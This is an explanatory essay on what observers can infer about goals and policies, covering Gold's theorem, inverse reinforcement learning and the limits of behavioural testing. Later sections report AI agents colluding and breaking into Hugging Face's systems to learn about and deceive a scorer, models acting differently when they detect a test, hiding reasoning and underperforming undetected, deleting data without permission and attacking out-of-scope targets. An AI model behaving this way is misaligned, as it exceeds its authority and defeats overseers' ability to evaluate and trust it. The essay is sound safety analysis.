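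If the rule may permit any finite set of actions, or every action in an infinite set, the class of possible rules is superfinite, so by Gold's proof no observer can identify the rule in every case. This example only illustrates the theorem, since people who write rules for real systems rarely choose from such a class. A smaller class can be learnable, such as one where each rule permits either everything or at most fifty actions.

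Researchers who infer constraints from demonstrations have a similar problem, because a demonstrator shows only what the rules allow. One approach is to assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's goal. Suppose a courier wants to arrive quickly, and would take a shortcut through a park on half of all trips if the rules allowed it. If the trips are independent, the chance of twenty in a row without the shortcut is about one in a million, so its absence is strong evidence of a ban. This indirect negative evidence depends on knowing the courier's goal, because otherwise the observer can't rule out that the courier prefers the longer route.

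### Staying close to the examples

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, considered a less demanding aim in her post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Her system has to make more things like the examples, but it does not need to find the exact boundary between good and bad ones. She imagines a machine that builds burritos atom by atom. It learns a probability distribution over burritos from files describing existing ones, and ideally it would sample new burritos from that distribution.

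The machine may be able to build only some of these burritos, in which case it has to draw from a different distribution. Taylor measures the risk by the largest factor by which this change raises any burrito's probability. If the burritos that the machine can build have a total probability of 1/8 under the learned distribution, each becomes eight times as likely. She would call this three "bits of unnaturalness", because 8 = 2³. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from one burrito is then at most eight times the expected harm under the learned distribution. If the total probability were one in a trillion, the limit would be a trillion times that expected harm, which is too high to be of almost any use.

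Like a language generator, this machine can succeed without identifying the target. But it relies on probabilities, which Taylor supposes a computer with unlimited power learns by Solomonoff's method. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, since twenty independent burritos at three bits each add up to sixty bits. The approach can also rule out harmless new methods, because any new way of making burritos tends to produce burritos that the old ways rarely produced.

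### Different goals with the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function that explains observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and an agent learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay.

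In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the costs that a control system minimises. They also point out that the observer can learn the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If every state keeps recurring, the proportions converge to the policy's probabilities.

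In Gold's problem, a complete text determines the target, but learning is difficult because the learner has seen only part of the text. In inverse reinforcement learning, even the complete policy doesn't determine the reward function. This violates the condition in Gold's abstract model that no infinite sequence of information may describe two different objects. Negative evidence like an informant's doesn't help, because a complete policy already shows which actions the agent never takes.

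Some of the alternative reward functions are degenerate. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal, including the observed one. Another function rewards the agent only for doing what it was observed to do. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the earliest machine-learning papers on the problem. They chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin. This excludes the constant reward, but the data don't show that the selected function is the true one.

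Other alternatives look like sensible goals. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a large family of them, called potential shaping. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. States where the process ends have potential 0.

For example, suppose a robot can go from its start S to its destination G directly or through a midpoint M. Let γ = 1/2, Φ(S) = 2, Φ(M) = 12 and Φ(G) = 0.

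| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to G | 4 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| S to M | 0 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 |
| M to G | 10 | 0 − 12 = −12 | −2 |

Under the original rewards, the direct route is worth 4 and the route through M is worth 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. Under the new rewards, they are worth 2 and 4 + ½ × (−2) = 3. The route through M is better by 1 in both cases, so the robot takes it. But the original function rewards the robot for arriving at G from M, while the new one rewards it for reaching M and penalises it for going on to G.

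This works for any potential Φ. After discounting, the amount that shaping adds for entering a state cancels the amount it subtracts for leaving, so only −Φ(S) remains, which is the same for every route from S.

### Which ambiguities matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies these ambiguities by which changes to a reward function can't be detected from each kind of data. We can call one such change redistribution. Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for x and 0 for y average 5, and so do rewards of −90 for x and 100 for y. The action has the same value in both cases, so we can't tell from the agent's choices which pair of rewards is correct.

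The table gives some of their results for unlimited data from a single known environment. In the table, a noisy agent takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, and the observer knows how strong the noise is. Noisy comparisons are choices between two courses of action by a person who makes mistakes in the same way.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
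|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisy agent | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and changes to moves that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of partial courses of action | Changes to impossible moves only |

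Noise in an agent's choices makes them more informative about its goals. A perfect agent's choices show only which action is best, but the frequency of a noisy agent's mistakes also shows how much better that action is than the alternatives. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the form the observer assumes.

An ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who only wants to know which route the robot should take can use either reward function from the example. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. Comparisons without noise are an exception, because they may show that outcome A is better than B and B better than C, but not whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

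A change of environment can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. In the redistribution example, suppose that x now occurs 90% of the time. The first reward function then gives the action an average reward of 9, and the second gives it −71. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the observer can't detect redistribution, the inferred reward function may assign any average reward to every action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

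### Watching the agent elsewhere

If several reward functions fit an agent's behaviour in one environment, its behaviour in another may separate them. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh took this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), where the observer chooses what to see, like a learner that asks questions. They distinguished two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the choice of scale, since doubling every reward or adding the same constant to each doesn't change what is optimal. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed behaviour is optimal under goals that really differ. An observer who can place the agent in any environment can eliminate experimental ambiguity with a small number of environments. If only some environments are available, a simple rule that picks the next one greedily gets close to the most information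 possible for a given number of trials.

Cao and colleagues gave exact results for agents that receive a bonus for acting randomly, and so take every action with some probability. With a single environment, the observer can assign any value to each state (the total reward the agent can expect from there on), and exactly one reward function then explains the policy. With ten states and four actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The observer chooses the other ten, which are the values of the states.

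They then proved that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to an added constant. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments are not different enough if shaping the true reward function with one potential in the first and another potential in the second produces the same new function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the observations may come from two experts, as long as both have the same reward function.

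One observation of the robot with a lower discount factor, which makes it less patient, is enough to tell the two goals apart. If γ falls to 0.3, the original rewards make the route through M worth 3 and the direct route worth 4, so the robot takes the direct route. The shaped rewards make the route through M worth 3.4 and the direct route worth 2, so the robot still goes through M.

Whether a new environment with the same discount factor helps depends on what determines the rewards. Suppose the action that used to take the robot from S to M now takes it straight to G. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, as Cao and colleagues assume, the two actions at S keep their rewards. The original function gives 0 to the changed action and 4 to the other, while the shaped one gives them 4 and 2, so the robot's choice shows which function is correct. But if rewards also depend on where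 the robot ends up, shaping subtracts 2 from the reward for each action, because both now lead to G, and the robot makes the same choice under both functions. Ng and colleagues' result implies that this happens in every environment with the same discount factor, so no number of them would distinguish the two functions. For the same reason, the ambiguity can't lead to wrong predictions in those environments.

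### Goals and flaws in planning

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a goal into actions, whether the agent does so perfectly or with noise of a known form. People also make systematic mistakes, such as planning only for the near future or letting an irrelevant number influence a price. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without knowing how the agent plans.

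An agent can be modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. A planner that ignores R and always returns π fits the observed policy when paired with any reward function. So without assumptions about the planner, the agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

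Suppose a woman always walks home by the longest route. She may enjoy the walk and plan well, or she may want to get home quickly and be consistently wrong about distances. Watching her in other towns need not show which is true, because both explanations may fit there too. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity worse than the earlier ones. An assistant that tried to help her could do great harm, because whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

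A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as Chater and Vitányi's learner does with grammars. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They consider three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for all others
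- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair that fits. A program can compute the policy π from any fitting pair by applying the planner to the reward function, and a few more lines turn π into one of the degenerate pairs. So even if a person's real goals and biases give the shortest description of the behaviour, the description given by a degenerate pair is only slightly longer.

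Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, we can replace R with −R and use a planner that reverses the sign of its input before doing what p does. This produces the same behaviour and lengthens the program by little more than two minus signs. An agent that pursues R competently therefore looks the same as one that has the goal −R but always plans for the opposite.

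These results depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to describe the true pair with one symbol and every other pair with a very long string. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. They also give evidence, but no proof, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of anchoring, for example, would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this claim about complexity is false, simplicity would still give almost no reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

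Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about goals or planning that observation alone can't justify. People infer each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

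Treating mistakes as random noise handles repeated mistakes badly. If a person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, independently each time, the chance of ten wrong choices in a row is one in ten billion. An observer who assumes this kind of noise and sees someone make the same mistake ten times will therefore conclude that it was intentional. Owain Evans and colleagues instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This helps if the modelled biases include the ones the person has.

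An observer who only wants to imitate the agent can avoid the problem by learning just the policy. The goal matters when a machine has to do better than the person it learned from, because it must identify which parts of the person's behaviour were mistakes.

### Mistaking means for ends

A wrong assumption about how people choose can have severe effects even when the inferred reward function is almost right. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, discusses systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between two short pieces of behaviour. Under the usual model, people prefer the piece that earns more reward within its own length. If the only reward is for reaching a treasure, this model predicts that people will be indifferent between two pieces that both stop short of it. People would in fact choose the one that gets closer, so the learned function rewards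 getting closer as an end in itself.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The program climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

Van Roy explains such failures with a three-state example. An agent starts in a common state, which has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It must then pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 to reach the real goal. The goal has a large reward and leads back to the common state. Suppose the large reward is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

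Suppose the learned function assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Under this function, a full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved in a 2026 conference paper that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

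Potential shaping also rewards the agent for reaching useful states, but it does no damage because it subtracts that reward at the next step, so the agent gains nothing by staying. Marklund and Van Roy's 2024 remedy changes the assumption about how people choose. Their model adds the value of the last state to each piece's score, and learns both rewards and values from the choices. This removes a known error, but the learned goals will still only be as good as the new assumption.

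### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to establish why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

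The agents had tasks from a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve secret data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents may have wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, or to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Either motive could lead an agent to search the same private files, so the break-in is little evidence for one over the other. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scorer was probably the main motive.

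Part of their evidence is that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data without solving the tasks, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible. Stolen solutions would therefore have added little. But the agents' messages and written reasoning show that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject data obtained in the wrong way.

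The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and in shared infrastructure or passwords in 66. It also found opportunistic exploration in 44 and a wish to help other agents in 21. Since most agents had both of the leading motives, these counts don't show which mattered more. The model judged the scorer to be the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is weak evidence because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels carefully. They also note that an agent might look for other agents' records to learn about the scorer. The labelling model was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and it often accepted the agents' point of view uncritically.

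The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version didn't read the records, and the agents could have passed by submitting the data they had. An observer who saw only their actions, and assumed they knew this, might conclude that they didn't care about passing. Their written reasoning showed the false belief, which makes their behaviour understandable as an attempt to pass. But written reasoning is also something an agent produces, and using it as evidence of motive assumes that it reflects what led to the action.

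The agents' responses to changing circumstances give some evidence of their goals. One leading agent sent others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to abandon the attack, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have stopped running. A better test would be to run the agents again with the solutions available but no information about the scorer, and see whether they still attacked. The investigators couldn't do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Agents that recognised the new run as a test also might not have behaved as they did in July.

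## Inferring a policy from behaviour under test

A tester who only wants to predict what a system will do can try to learn its policy and ignore its goals. In the simplest case, a policy is a function that gives one action for each situation. The tester chooses situations as inputs and sees the resulting actions. This evidence is like an informant's, as it is when learning any function from its values, so Gold's theorem about text doesn't directly apply.

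### The first failure

Suppose we number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3, … and know that the system has one of these policies:

- P∞ complies with the rules on every input.
- For each n, Pₙ fails on input n and complies on all the others.

A tester can identify this class in the limit by trying the inputs in order. The tester guesses P∞ until a failure appears on some input n, then guesses Pₙ and keeps that guess. Every guess is right if the policy is P∞. If it is P₅₈, the guesses are wrong for the first 57 inputs and right from the 58th on.

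The tester succeeds only because they can see when the system fails to comply. The sets of inputs on which these policies comply make up the class described earlier, which contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. No learner can identify this class from positive examples alone, so someone who sees only a log of the inputs on which the system complied can't identify its policy, even in the limit.

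But no finite run of passes shows that the policy is P∞. After 1,000 different inputs without a failure, P∞ fits the results, and so does Pₙ for every n that the tester hasn't tried. Choosing the inputs cleverly doesn't help, because some always remain untested. In Gold's terms, the tester can announce Pₙ as a final answer as soon as the failure appears, but can never safely announce P∞.

A real system accepts finitely many inputs, but usually far too many to test them all. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

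If the policy can be any computable function, no computable learner can identify it, even if the learner eventually sees the action for every input. Gold proved this in 1967 with an argument like the earlier one about recursive languages and informants. As before, enumeration fails because the learner could wait forever for a program that never finishes.

### Watching the computation

In *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) studied what a learner gains from information about how a system computes its answers. They first showed that inputs and outputs are enough if the learner knows a suitable limit on the running time. Suppose the learner knows that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the input's length. It can then list pairs of a program and a time limit, such as 5n³ steps for an input of length n, and drop any pair whose program gives a wrong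 answer or exceeds the limit on any input seen so far. Every check ends, so the learner eventually settles on a program that is right on all inputs.

If the learner knows no such limit, it can use a clock instead. Papazov and Flammarion give the example of a robot that enters inputs at a terminal and times the answers. The times give the robot only an upper limit on the number of steps, correct up to an unknown constant factor. The robot can list pairs of a program and a factor c, and run each program for c times that limit. This makes every computable policy learnable.

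The result holds without further assumptions if the observed system is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. For other systems, we must assume that a Turing machine can imitate them with no more than a known slowdown.

An observer may also see every external step, as a student sees what a teacher writes on a blackboard but not what happens in the teacher's brain. For a Turing machine, the observer sees each symbol the machine reads or writes and each movement along its tape, but not its internal states. Papazov and Flammarion showed that seeing these steps reduces the problem to learning a finite-state machine that turns sequences of inputs into sequences of outputs, a task at which enumeration also succeeds.

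Even with this much information, the learner can't tell when it has seen enough. A characteristic set for a policy is a finite set of inputs that makes the learner's guess correct, whatever other inputs it has seen. Papazov and Flammarion proved that no program can compute such sets from the descriptions of Turing machines, even if the learner sees every external step. We can see why by comparing two policies for any program k. On input n, both run k for n steps, and those steps look identical to the learner. Policy A then complies regardless of the result, while policy B fails if k halted at exactly step n.

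- If program k halts, A and B differ on one input. Some input in their characteristic sets must then produce different observations. Otherwise the learner would make the same guess for both policies after seeing all the inputs in both sets, and it couldn't be right about both.
- If program k never halts, A and B produce the same observations on every input.

Policy B is Pₙ if program k halts at step n, and P∞ if it never halts. If we could compute the two characteristic sets, we could solve the halting problem by running both policies on them.

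Enumeration is also extremely slow. A Turing machine with two tape symbols has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible instruction tables if it has five states, and about 4 × 10³⁵ if it has ten. For language models, this slowness is a greater obstacle than computability. Papazov and Flammarion note that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, amount to complex finite-state machines if they calculate with limited precision and read a limited amount of text.

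### Policies that depend on the test

So far, the policy has been the same whether or not anyone is testing the system. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops this assumption. In this preprint, a policy gives the probability of each action, given the history of the interaction and a signal that the system can observe. The main definitions are:

- An evaluation regime is a test procedure that lets the tester observe only a finite set of histories.
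- A system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal that carries information about the regime.
- A hypothesis specifies the system's policy in all circumstances. It is verifiable under a regime if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the tester could observe.

Evaluation awareness in this sense doesn't require understanding or intention. A system has it if it fails outside tests because it relied on some accidental feature of the tests.

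Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on the signal.
3. There are two hypotheses whose policies agree on all the histories that the tester can observe but differ on others.

The theorem implies that the tester can't distinguish the two hypotheses in assumption 3, so no test under that regime can identify either from behaviour alone.

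This conclusion follows almost immediately from assumption 3. If two policies give every action the same probability in every history the tester can observe, they also give every test result the same probability. The theorem doesn't show that a real system has an indistinguishable alternative. Its proof doesn't require evaluation awareness. P∞ and P₁₀₀₁ ignore all signals, but a tester who tries only the first 1,000 inputs can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as an illustration that depends on its assumptions, not as a universal impossibility result.

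Evaluation awareness can prevent even endless testing from identifying a system's policy. Suppose a system always receives the signal "test" during tests and "use" at other times. A tester who tries every input will get the same results from a policy that always complies as from one that complies only when the signal is "test". As with reward functions, a complete record fits two different targets, which Gold's abstract model doesn't allow.

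We can restore a fixed target by treating each combination of input and signal as one situation. The tester then sees the policy in only half of its situations. Papazov and Flammarion allow for restricted inputs of this kind, but require the learner to be right only about inputs that can appear. By that standard, a learner that observes only tests has to learn only how the system behaves in tests.

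Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the safe bridge in tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, and another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

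The preprint also gives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and use. Let I be the information, in bits, that the signal carries about whether the system is in a test or in use, assuming the two are equally likely. I is then between 0 and 1, and the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, I must be at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. If I is 0.5 or more, the limit rules nothing out, because √(2I) is then at least 1 and probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

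This limit holds only if the signal covers everything the system observes, including the task itself. A test made of unusual tasks therefore leaks information even if nothing in it mentions testing. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) measures the leak in the same way and describes a simple policy that could exploit it. Under this policy, the system behaves safely when the probability that it is being tested, given what it has observed, exceeds a threshold, and follows another policy otherwise.

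### How often models recognise a test

AI developers usually measure evaluation awareness by whether a model appears to recognise a test. These measurements don't show how much testing changes the model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

Many artificial tests are easy to recognise. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 classified the company's existing evaluations as tests 99.72% of the time and real use as a test 5.38% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's newer method, which replays past conversations and lets the new model continue them. GPT-5.2 classified these simulations as tests 5.12% of the time.

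The simulation could greatly reduce the leak. If tests and real use are equally common, GPT-5.2's judgement carries about 0.83 bits of information about whether an interaction is a test or real use under the existing evaluations, and about 0.00002 bits under the simulation. But the model may also respond to signs that this judgement doesn't reflect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from within the company. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original runs, which were real use, was 0.76%, but those came from several different models, so the difference can't be used to tell how much more often Astra suspects a test in simulation than in real use.

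OpenAI considers another check more informative. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Another model might do better, so this result gives only a minimum for how much the simulation reveals, while applying Santos-Grueiro's limit would require a maximum.

Astra also behaved better than Sol in this simulation, and the awareness visible in its reasoning doesn't seem to explain why. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, which is 53% fewer for Astra. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged runs.

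Written reasoning can miss much of a model's awareness, however. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview by Anthropic, another AI developer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The summary also breaks the results down by individual turns of conversation:

| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
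|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal activity only | 6.5% |
| Written output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

In about 86% of the turns with clear evidence, that evidence was only internal. Someone who read only the output would have missed it.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 expressed awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, says Opus 4.8 expressed more awareness than recent models on one measure but less on another. Anthropic thought the second measure was wrong. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that Anthropic's report underestimates the model's awareness. It also warns that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

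### Limiting the possible policies

Santos-Grueiro accepts that a tester might be able to identify a policy if the possible policies were severely restricted, for example to those that can't represent context. A tester can also identify the behaviour of a finite-state machine if they know the maximum number of states it can have. If two machines with at most s states behave differently, they give different outputs on some sequence of at most 2s − 1 inputs. If a machine has two possible inputs and at most twenty states, a tester who can restart it could identify its behaviour by trying all of the about 550 billion sequences of 39 inputs. A language model has vastly more possible states, so knowing that the number is finite doesn't help a tester in practice.

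Another possible restriction comes from training. If training favours simple policies, it may rarely produce one that behaves well only in tests, since such a policy needs an extra rule for telling tests from real use. Santos-Grueiro built a language model whose policy depends on whether it is under evaluation. This shows that such policies are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them. With evidence of how strongly training favours simplicity, a tester could judge such a policy unlikely, but still couldn't identify which policy the model has.

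### Guarantees about a stated distribution

A tester can also estimate how often the policy fails on inputs from a stated distribution, without identifying the policy. If 3,000 independent inputs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This works for any fixed policy, so the tester doesn't have to restrict the class of possible policies.

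In OpenAI's simulation, for example, the monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Suppose the 54,218 tasks were an independent random sample, the simulation was faithful and the monitor missed nothing. We could then be 95% confident that each model takes such actions on fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind.

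Very rare failures can still escape such a test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves lower bounds on a tester's error when the inputs that trigger a failure are rare among the test samples. If one input in 100,000 triggers the failure, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Over the next 100 million inputs, the system would fail about 1,000 times. According to the preprint, a tester can't avoid these bounds by choosing each new input based on earlier results.

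The guarantee also covers only the distribution the tester sampled. If the system behaves differently when it detects a test, its failure rate in tests may be a poor estimate of its failure rate in real use. Deployment simulation reduces this problem by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports predictions, registered in advance, of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in deployment. OpenAI can find errors in the method by comparing such predictions with what the model later does. But the simulation can only represent risks that occur often enough in current use.

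Tests that use difficult cases can reveal failures that random samples miss, but they don't measure how often failures occur in normal use. In one such test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the assigned area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never attacked it. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real settings.

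### Evidence from inside the system

Two policies that produce the same actions in every test may still compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore suggests recording a system's internal states along with its inputs and actions. If the policies produce different internal states during tests, the tester can tell them apart. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also reports that probing internal states can overcome the barrier that rare triggers create.

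To use a difference in internal states to show which policy is safe, the tester must know what the difference means. A tester could read the whole program for policy B, which fails when program k halts, and still have no general method for finding out whether B ever fails. This limit applies to methods that must work for every program, so a tester may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

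Written reasoning is easier to interpret than internal activity, but a model can influence what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so without such pressure, but OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

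Researchers can also alter a model's internal states and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic had evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card. So Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and reran some behavioural tests. If a model behaves worse afterwards, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, although the change could also have disrupted something else. If its behaviour stays the same, that is some evidence that it did not depend on recognising the test, but the researchers may have missed the relevant representations.
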